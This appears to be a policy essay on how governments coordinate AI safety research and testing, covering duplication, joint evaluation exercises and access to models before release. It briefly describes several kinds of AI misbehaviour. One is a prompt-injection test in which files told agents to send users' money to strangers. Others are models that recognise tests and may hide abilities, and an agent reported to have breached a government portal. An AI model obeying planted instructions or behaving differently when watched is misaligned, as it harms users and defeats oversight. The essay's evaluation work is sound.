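Scientists and diplomats increasingly call AI safety a global public good, but they mean different things by it. Blomquist and colleagues compared four statements from 2024. Scientists meeting in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety used the term for safety measures and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed, applied it to scientific understanding. A Chinese report used it for the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included the skills and infrastructure that poorer countries lack.

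Blomquist and colleagues try to clarify this by separating the good itself from the means of providing it. Living in a world where AI systems do not cause disasters is a public good, because nobody can be safe from a global catastrophe unless their neighbours are safe too. A testing laboratory is only a means to that end, and its owner can keep others out. The distinction helps a government decide what to fund, because much of what people call a public good can be withheld by its owner or used up.

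They also question whether to use the label at all. If AI safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies might invest less in safety research if the world expects them to give away the results. Poorer countries have heard similar language in climate negotiations, where they feared that common rules would slow their growth to solve a problem that others had caused. To address this, the climate treaty gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities".

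The concern about accountability is well founded. The theory of public goods explains why countries will spend too little, but it does not settle who should pay. In the worked example, each country pays in proportion to its benefit. Charging countries according to the risk their companies create would be just as consistent with the economics, and arguably fairer. Blomquist and colleagues recommend no particular policy and do not estimate how much safety research is missing, so their paper supports the general case for cooperation without showing how large the gain would be.

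### Does the leading country need the others?

The United States has most of the leading developers, so an American official might reasonably ask what sharing would add to what the country already has. Evidence from the First World War partly supports this objection. American biologists, who relied mostly on research from home and from allies, lost less than American biochemists did. A country that is ahead in every part of a field has less to learn from abroad.

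Probably no country is that far ahead in AI safety. American authors contributed to only 21% of the AI safety articles in ETO's count, although the country's lead in unpublished company research is probably larger. Good researchers also need good ideas from elsewhere. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. These scientists published more to begin with, but the finding still suggests that isolation would do considerable harm to research in a country with many excellent scientists.

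A leading country can also pay for safety research by itself. Blomquist and colleagues call such states a "privileged group", meaning that they have the resources to supply a public good and benefit enough to do so whatever others contribute. In the worked example, the largest country would pay for the first $25 million by itself. It still gains more than anyone else from a joint fund, because every dollar the others add is one it would not have spent itself.

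That conclusion changes if the leader must give something up to join, such as details of its models that help its companies stay ahead. Suppose the loss is worth $50 million. The leader's gain of $35 million would not cover it, but the six countries together gain $64 million, so the others could still make joining worthwhile for the leader by paying more of the bill. If the loss were $70 million, no division of the bill would satisfy everyone. A leader would therefore be right to refuse some kinds of sharing, particularly with a rival, but not all. For example, telling another government that a widely used model has a dangerous fault gives away very little, and the leader's own citizens are safer if foreign users stop relying on that model.

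## When is duplicated research wasteful, and when is it useful?

Countries that fund research separately will sometimes pay for the same work twice, but some of this repetition is useful. Removing all of it would make the research less reliable and less likely to succeed, which weakens the common argument that countries should coordinate to avoid the expense.

Suppose a Canadian team builds a test for deception in AI models. If a Korean team then builds the same test because it hasn't heard of the Canadian one or can't get the code, that is duplication, and the second team's money is mostly wasted. If the Korean team reruns the Canadian test to see whether it gets the same result, that is replication. If it looks for deception in a different way, for example by studying the model's internal workings rather than its answers, that is a parallel attempt at the same goal. Fragmentation is a separate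 problem that occurs when both teams' experiments are too small to give a clear answer, or when the teams measure deception so differently that nobody can combine their results.

### The arithmetic of parallel attempts

Suppose each team has a 20% chance of solving a problem. If five teams try unrelated approaches, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

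Now suppose all five teams choose the same approach. It has a 40% chance of being sound, and if it is sound, each team has a 50% chance of making it work. Each team still has a 20% chance of success (0.4 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one team succeeds is only about 39% (0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵)).

| Number of teams | Chance of success, different approaches | Chance of success, one shared approach |
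|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

No amount of money can raise the last column above 40%, because the shared approach has a 60% chance of being wrong. A second team on that approach still raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, since the first team may make a mistake. A second team on a new approach would raise it more at the same cost, unless the new approach had less than a 12.5% chance of working.

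Variety is even more valuable when only one approach can work. If exactly one of five candidates works, and any competent team that tries it will succeed, five teams trying different approaches are certain to solve the problem, while five teams trying the same one have only a 20% chance.

Running everything in parallel can be expensive, however. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concluded that the US Air Force had the clearest case for parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, was very uncertain which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. A funder can also start several projects and stop most of them early. The paper recommends parallel work where the early stages can remove much of the uncertainty.

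Suppose a full project costs $10 million, but the first $1 million shows whether the approach is sound. A funder could start all five projects for $5 million, then pay one team with a sound approach to finish. This gives a 46% chance of success for at most $14 million. Funding all five to the end would give a 67% chance for $50 million.

Alignment research meets Nelson's first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the project, because an experiment on a frontier model costs much more than employing a mathematician. Early results can also mislead, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

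### Why rival teams crowd together

Research teams left to themselves may not choose varied enough approaches. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) modelled two rival teams that each pick a project. Society benefits from the better result, whoever produces it, but each team wants to be the winner. When one team moves to a less crowded approach, the other becomes more likely to succeed when the first fails. Society gains from this, but the team that moved does not, so both stay too close to the obvious approach. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

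The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, including that unusual projects either cost more or are less likely to succeed. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) found, in a different model, that neither companies nor society preferred similar or dissimilar projects for their own sake. Crowding is therefore a plausible risk of competition, but not an inevitable result.

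The main version of Dasgupta and Maskin's model also gives the whole reward to the winner, which is too extreme for science. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that biologists who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. Such a small penalty probably makes crowding worse. In the version of the model where projects simply succeed or fail, a team that loses little by coming second has little reason to avoid an approach that others are already trying.

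### COVID-19 trials that could not give an answer

The best evidence on fragmentation comes from medicine, where researchers must register their clinical trials publicly. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials in the pandemic's first 100 days. The median trial aimed to recruit 120 people, and 110 of the trials tested the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on its own.

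Such trials were much too small. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* reports that if 20% of patients die without a drug that prevents a quarter of deaths, a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. It found that the median planned group size in randomised trials was 134.

Sacks, North and colleagues, in *The Landscape of COVID-19 Research in the United States*, calculated what American researchers could have learned by combining their trials. Nine late-stage trials tested hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine, with a median of 500 patients. A trial of that size had a 16% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 15% to 12%. One trial with all 9,481 patients would have had a 99% chance. Combining the results afterwards is difficult because many of the trials measured different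 things, such as deaths or the severity of symptoms.

Few of the trials were exact copies of one another. In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) examined 500 trials and classified only 19 (about 4% of those they could assess) as potentially redundant. Another 14% differed from an earlier trial only in the main outcome, sometimes trivially, as when one trial recorded the time to death and another the share of patients who died. On a looser test, 82% had the same kind of patients and treatment as an earlier trial. A coordinator who banned only exact repeats would have stopped 19 trials and left most of this overlap in place.

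Hutchinson and colleagues judged 30% of the trials informative. Janet Woodcock, then at the US government's Operation Warp Speed, expected usable data from only about 6% of the groups in trials, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force ‘Soul Searching’ Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. The 30% may be too low, because Hutchinson and colleagues required that neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, which would have ruled out RECOVERY, the most celebrated trial of the pandemic.

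According to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, the RECOVERY trial recruited 11,303 patients at 176 British hospitals between 19 March and 8 June 2020, and announced on 16 June that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2020) reports that 22.9% of the 2,104 patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received only the usual care. In a trial of 150 patients split evenly, the same rates would mean about 17 deaths with the drug and 19 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RECOVERY's sample was also large enough for the paper to show that the drug helped patients on oxygen or ventilators but not those who needed neither. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* estimates that dexamethasone has saved between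 half a million and two million lives.

RECOVERY's organisers tested several drugs at once, comparing each with the same kind of usual care and using the same measure of success. This combination of parallel attempts and a common method is probably the best model for coordinating safety research.

RECOVERY was a national trial, though, so it is better evidence for the value of scale than for international cooperation. The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial shows that many countries can follow one design. It recruited over 9,000 patients in 30 countries, according to *COVID-19 clinical trials*, and found that hydroxychloroquine and a combination of HIV drugs did not work. RECOVERY tested the same treatments, and the overlap was useful because doctors had been giving hydroxychloroquine widely and one negative trial might not have persuaded them to stop.

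Small samples are less of a problem in automated tests of AI than in medical trials. Distinguishing a model that misbehaves 2% of the time from one that does so 3% of the time takes about 3,800 runs of each, which is far easier than finding 7,600 patients. The medical comparison fits better when an experiment needs people, such as a test of whether a model helps amateurs carry out dangerous laboratory work. Several institutes could recruit participants for one such study instead of each running its own that is too small to be conclusive.

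### Racing produces worse work

Competition can also cause duplication by lowering quality, since somebody may have to repeat a rushed experiment. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured competition's effect on quality in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Biologists deposit the structures they find in a public database, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. The scores measure how carefully a team worked, regardless of the protein's importance.

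Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts researchers could have known beforehand. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with structures at the 10th. The higher-ranked structures were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

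Hill and Stein found evidence that the link between a protein's importance and the poor quality of its published structures is not explained entirely by important proteins being harder to study. The link was weaker among federally funded groups whose task was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been just as strong in those groups. In a survey experiment covering several fields, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

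Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by doing a completely new experiment, but this cost more than if the first team had slowed down. Hill and Stein put the cost of these improvements at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

AI safety institutes could do for their field what the federal groups did for biology, if governments do not reward them for being first to report on a new model. They would have to resist time pressure that biologists do not face, because a test result is much less useful months after a model's release.

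### How much of this happens in AI safety?

The clearest measurements come from a small experiment in late 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes shared their code and output logs and discovered that their software extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how much it could write. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

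On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. The institutes had deliberately given the model different instructions, and the American team had spent more time improving its own. A nine-point gap could easily be larger than the real difference between two models, so anyone who compared a British score for one model with an American score for another might pick the weaker model.

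This covered only one model and a few benchmarks, and the institutes chose easy benchmarks because they wanted to study their methods. It is strong evidence that separate tests can give results that nobody can compare, but it does not show how often that happens with the tests that matter most, such as those of whether a model can help with cyber attacks.

The experiment is also a good argument for replication. If the three institutes had divided the benchmarks between them to save money, and Singapore had taken mathematics, the only published mathematics score would have been 89.9%, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the mistake.

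Other complaints about duplication in AI safety have much less evidence behind them. Many benchmarks plainly test similar things, but there appears to be no estimate of how much money the overlap wastes. Developers also complain that they must answer similar requests from several governments. The complaint is plausible, since each request for access takes up engineers' and lawyers' time, but no public count shows how many requests overlap or what they cost. Developers also have an interest in being tested less, so their complaints alone are weak evidence.

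There is little evidence on how much AI safety research is duplicated, partly because no rule requires researchers to register projects before they start, as medical researchers must. Counting published papers would miss much of the duplication, because failed projects are rarely published. Dasgupta and Maskin make this point about science in general, observing that historians notice when two people make the same discovery but not when ten people fail at the same experiment. A public register of funded projects, including failed ones, would cost little and would help both to measure duplication and to prevent some of it.

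Governments have started working to make their evaluations more comparable. The institutes from the 2024 experiment belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has members from nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers the settings for running a model and the rules for scoring its answers, the kinds of differences that caused problems in 2024. UK AISI says agreeing on these should make evaluations more comparable. To test this, institutes would have to follow the guide separately and compare their scores.

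### The danger of a single agenda

A coordinator with enough influence could put every team on the approach that looked best at the time, as in the last column of the table. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models competing companies and finds that a merger reduces duplicated research but also reduces the variety of projects developed. Merging research funds could have the same effect.

Separate funders also give unusual ideas more chances. Suppose a good but strange proposal has a 30% chance of convincing any one panel. If three panels judge it independently, it has a 66% chance of convincing at least one. Bad proposals benefit too, so one that has a 10% chance of fooling a single panel has a 27% chance of fooling at least one of three. That is usually an acceptable tradeoff in alignment research, where a typical grant is small. But the benefit depends on the panels being independent,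 and it mostly disappears if the three governments consult the same few advisers.

The field already depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving. Governments can add variety by choosing projects differently. If they used the foundation's choices as a guide, they would add money without reducing the risk that everyone makes the same mistake.

Shared methods carry a similar risk. If all three institutes had used the same software in 2024 and it had contained the Singaporean error, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90%, and their agreement would have made the mistake more convincing. Institutes should therefore agree on what to report before they agree on how to test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the Network's members want evaluators to explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. But the members and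 companies at its discussions could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results. But it would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or that would let developers train their models on the test questions. Replicating the most sensitive tests will therefore require private arrangements between institutes.

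A coordinator should try to remove accidental repetition, needless differences in what researchers measure, and studies too small to be conclusive. It can do most of this by sharing information and setting a minimum size for studies, without choosing research topics. It should protect independent checks and rival approaches, even when they look like duplication in a budget. One large project is better only when several smaller ones would all be too small to succeed, which is the usual argument for a single international laboratory.

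### Dividing the work between institutes

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed that the Network focus on urgent topics that suit the institutes' skills and on which they would achieve more together than separately. This sensible test excludes a lot of work, such as a project in which ten institutes each read and summarize the same paper, because they achieve no more than they would separately.

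So far the members have mainly divided up questions of method. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a complete AI system rather than only the model inside it, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about what to prioritize when time and money are short. Dividing the testing itself would save far more money but would be riskier.

Suppose ten institutes want to test a model for ten kinds of risk. The model has one hidden fault of each kind, and any institute has a 20% chance of missing a fault it looks for. If every institute tests for everything, they run 100 evaluations. If each takes one risk, they run only ten but miss two faults on average. Adding a second institute for each risk brings the total to 20 evaluations and cuts the average number of missed faults to 0.4. A third would require another ten evaluations and find only about 0.3 more faults. Two institutes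 for each risk is therefore a reasonable starting point, with more for the most serious risks.

A second institute doing the same work also protects the others if the first one stops. The American centre stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, and UK AISI lost several of its alignment researchers. If the other countries had all relied on either of them for a particular kind of test, they would have had to rebuild that expertise from nothing. The second institute should use its own code and look at its partner's only after both have a result, because teams that share software from the start are likely to miss the same faults.

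## What have governments done together so far, and what came of it?

Governments cooperate on testing AI mainly through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Engineers from the American, British and Singaporean institutes compared their work every week through the Network, which is how they found an error in their 2024 mathematics scores. Governments have also commissioned joint reviews of the evidence, and some pairs of institutes test models together. Very little of this work came with new research money, and much of it depends on access to American models. The US government restricted that access in September 2026.

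### How the Network began

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of that agreement and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members, although India has its own institute.

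In San Francisco, governments, foundations and an industry fund announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The United States offered $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for a wider programme in partner countries. Each funder controlled its own money, and they did not choose projects jointly. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, and it is unclear how much of the American share reached researchers. The full amount announced was less than a third of what the Alignment Project later raised. Research on detecting fakes also does little to show whether a model is deceptive.

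The members renamed the Network when they met in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part too. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, and the Network's new name commits members to measuring AI systems but not to any view of how dangerous they are.

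The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States involved. The US centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) notes that the preliminary consensus there reflected much of the centre's own work. NIST also promises that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The consensus was fairly thin. For example, the members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but UK AISI reported that there was no settled scientific method for doing so.

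### Three joint tests

The Network has completed three joint testing exercises, mainly to find out how a tester's choices affect the result. The exercises therefore provide more information about the tests than about the models.

| | First, October–November 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined | The same nine members, with Singapore and the UK leading one part each |
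| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Two that anyone can download | Two tested on leaks and fraud, two used as judges, two tested on hacking |
| Languages | Fourteen on one benchmark | Ten | Nine for leaks and fraud |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Over 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm | About 1,500 tasks on leaks and fraud, and two public sets of hacking challenges |
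| What varied | Instructions, software and limits on answers | Language, and whether a person or an AI model judged the answer | Language, judges, randomness, number of attempts, length limits, instructions and tools |

The first exercise produced the mismatched mathematics and reading scores. It also included a benchmark in fourteen languages, according to NIST, and the second exercise focused mainly on language.

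This time, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The network presented the work in Paris in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In the full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Baek and colleagues (2026) found that the strength of the safeguards varied between languages and kinds of harm, as did the reliability of the AI model that judged the answers. They recommend clearer instructions for human judges and translations that fit the local culture, since a Kenyan user might never type a literal translation of an English prompt.

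An earlier contest run by a Singaporean regulator showed that local speakers can draw many biased responses from models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got them to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

### Testing agents in nine languages

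The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and carry them out using tools such as email or a web browser. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the exercise to the Network's meeting in Vancouver that July.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In the third kind, the agent could leak information by accident, without any attacker. For example, it might be asked to post a list of tweets and fail to notice that one contained a password.

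*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work. Singapore adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks and ran the tests on its own software. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France contributed tasks from a benchmark of hidden instructions. Six countries translated the material and judged the answers in their own languages. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money, but an agent may behave differently if it notices that a tool is fake.

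Both models did poorly even in their best languages, passing about 57% and about 35% of the tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The highest pass rate in the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, was about 99%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because agents could fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some cases, by being unable to use the tools. The models and topics also differed between the exercises. There is still good reason to think agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, since an agent has to recognise a risk in the middle of a long task when nobody has mentioned it, but the size of the gap is unknown.

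The results on language are weaker still. Models did slightly better in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but this did not hold for every model or kind of task. The 1,500 tasks were about 160 different tasks in nine languages, so the margin of error for one model in one language is roughly eight percentage points either way. Different national teams also judged different languages, so a strict team in Seoul could have made a model look less safe in Korean than in French.

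The most useful finding was that the two AI models used as judges disagreed with human judges on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were more lenient in most languages. Testers increasingly use one AI model to grade another's work because nobody can read thousands of transcripts, but an institute that relied on these judges alone would have missed many of the failures its own staff could see. Using both models would not have solved the problem, since they also disagreed with each other.

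The UK led the other part, on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers gave two models the same public challenges. All began with ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, then each team changed different settings. Making the models' output more random reduced one model's success but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.

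Faults in the test computers may have mattered more than any of these settings. The models ran into such faults on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI thinks a more capable model would have worked around them, but the scores may still have been too low. The team found the faults by reading transcripts, with help from institutes in Canada, Kenya and South Korea, and could not have found them from the scores alone.

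The exercise also let countries take part before they had much capacity of their own. Australia joined before it had announced its institute, and the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the experts Australia drew on instead, from the national science agency, a university and three smaller organisations. The United States is not among the participants named for the second or third exercise.

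### The first best-practice guide

Twenty months after it first met, the Network (NAAIMES) finished a guide to automated evaluation, in which software or another AI model marks the tested model's answers. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, including new evaluators with small budgets. Members discussed it with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine learning conference.

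According to the guide, evaluators should first decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that the questions measure it, are neither too easy nor too hard, and are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

Next the evaluator has to find out what the model can do with good instructions. That means trying different instructions, which risks fitting them to the test. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three groups. With 100 questions, an evaluator might read the answers to three closely, use 75 to improve the instructions, and keep the other 22 for a single final measurement. The Network warns that skipping this step is one of the most common and serious mistakes in the field.

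To make results comparable, the guide requires evaluators to score every model in the same way, but it lets them give different models different instructions if the aim is to see each model at its best. This is sensible, because a clumsy prompt shows little about a model's abilities. But two careful institutes can follow the guide and still report different scores, as they did on the reading test in 2024, if one spends longer on the instructions. Because the guide also requires evaluators to record every setting, somebody could at least work out why the scores differ.

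Several other recommendations match problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators should compare an AI judge's marks with human ones on a sample, start with small trial runs, and read transcripts of failures to look for faults and cheating. They should also report any sign that a model has realised it is being tested. A model may notice the test without mentioning it, and measuring that unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

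The guide does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. Governments worried about AI attacks need most of this missing guidance. For agents, the Network refers readers to NIST and independent researchers, and UK AISI says the next round of guidance will focus particularly on agents.

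The members also could not say whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, or which steps an evaluator should skip when money is short. France's institute has since partly answered these questions by advising evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. It then advises them to start with a quick test and continue only if it finds something.

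Much of the detail comes from a draft guide that NIST had already written, so the Network can claim less of it as its own achievement. Still, the Network helped spread American technical work to nine other members, which is a real benefit of having one. No member has to follow the guide, and it is too recent to know how many will.

### Shared reviews and research agendas

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known joint assessment. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers. UK AISI staff coordinate the work. The report reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work, but it makes no policy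 recommendations.

The 2026 edition concludes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. Every government that relies on such tests needs to know this, and one shared review can inform them all for much less than 30 separate reviews would cost. The main weakness of an annual report is that it is slow. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the evidence was changing too quickly to wait for the next edition.

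The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 research agenda, groups the field's open problems under three headings: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It came out of a meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Agreement across that range of countries and companies is unusual. But the agenda is so broad that almost any safety project would fit in it, and no government attached a budget. A list of priorities has much more influence when a funder uses it to choose projects, as UK AISI did with its own list for the Alignment Project.

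The United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and each year they summarise the evidence on both the opportunities and the risks of non-military AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The UN panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, but the duplication seems cheap and probably worthwhile. Countries that had little say in the summit process may trust a UN panel more. If the panel and Bengio's report reached different conclusions about the same evidence, governments would also learn that the question was less settled than either suggested.

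None of the three pays for experiments. They pay for meetings, staff and writing, so they are useful for guiding funders but are a poor substitute for research funding.

### Agreements between two institutes

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together. That August, the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

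By the end of 2024, the two institutes had already jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Testing before release is probably the most valuable kind of cooperation, because the developer can still fix faults before the public has the model. The Network's own exercises could not have had that effect because they used older or openly available models. The two institutes continued their technical work together after the change of American president, and the Network's guide cites a joint British and American paper on how to read test records.

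Pairs of countries have also worked together productively. The third exercise had shown that agents can mishandle private data even when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) then jointly evaluated leaks during routine use, for example when an agent fails to identify information as sensitive. Two institutes can agree on a question like this much faster than ten can. Britain also signed agreements with Canada and Singapore in 2024, and Canada later joined the Alignment Project.

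### The American block on British testing

All this work depends on access to models, and most of the leading developers are American. These companies voluntarily let UK AISI test their models before release, but in 2026 the US government showed that it could interrupt this arrangement.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and UK AISI did not get to test it beforehand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

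On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

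This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software could find them in American government systems, and each additional organisation that has it adds a little risk. Officials were also under pressure because Australia had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. But British systems run much of the same software, and British ministers had just as much reason to want a warning.

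The request was for a delay, and nobody published a time limit. For a tester, a delay may have the same effect as a refusal, because a company that releases its model as soon as the American review ends leaves no time for a British one. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official also claimed that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That could be true even of GPT-6 Astra, if American officials had finished reviewing it before UK AISI began.

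It is unclear whether the request is why only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Both Mint and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* connect the two. However, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year, which could also be the reason.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the block. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The White House gave no public explanation. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the reversal as a sign of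 a softer American attitude to international safety work, and notes that Trump's new AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents.

UK AISI soon resumed publishing results on new OpenAI models. On 1 December, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network with no human defenders. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a test that had taken five months to build. It is unclear whether the institute had access to that model before its release.

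The known damage is therefore limited to one important model that UK AISI could not test in advance and a few weeks of uncertainty. The more serious problem is that Britain had no guarantee of access, even though UK AISI has more money than any other institute of its kind and Britain is a close American ally with a formal testing agreement. The minister regained access by persuasion, and he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last. Kenya or Singapore would have had much less influence in the same position.

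### Is the Network worth having?

There is a good case for the Network as a technical forum. It requires little beyond staff time, and its members found errors that they would probably have missed working separately. They now have a written account of how to run a common kind of test, and countries with little expertise have learned by taking part. The industry is taking at least some notice, since the Frontier Model Forum links to the report on the second exercise in its guidance on multilingual tests. A link is weak evidence of influence, but the guidance concerns chemical, biological and cyber risks, which are more serious than those the exercise covered.

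The Network has done less to reduce the danger from AI. It has no research fund and cannot require a developer to provide a model. It has not published results on the most dangerous abilities of a new frontier model, though the British and American institutes did so jointly, outside the Network, in 2024. There is no well-documented case of a company delaying or changing a release because of one of the Network's exercises. The guide covers tests with fixed questions, while the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved agents. The Network also could not secure Britain's access to models, even though Britain and the United States were both members.

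Both assessments are right, because they judge the Network by different standards. The Network does its narrow job reasonably well, though slowly, but it was never set up to fund research or compel companies. Its work is therefore not evidence that governments already coordinate their spending. The Alignment Project, which is outside the Network and includes only three national governments, has moved much more money.

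Sharing the tests themselves would be a natural next step for the Network, because a good one can take five months to build and a model may solve it on the first attempt. But the need for secrecy makes sharing difficult. The American centre and the company Scale AI recently developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Each institute that received the questions would slightly increase the risk of a leak, which would ruin the test for everyone.

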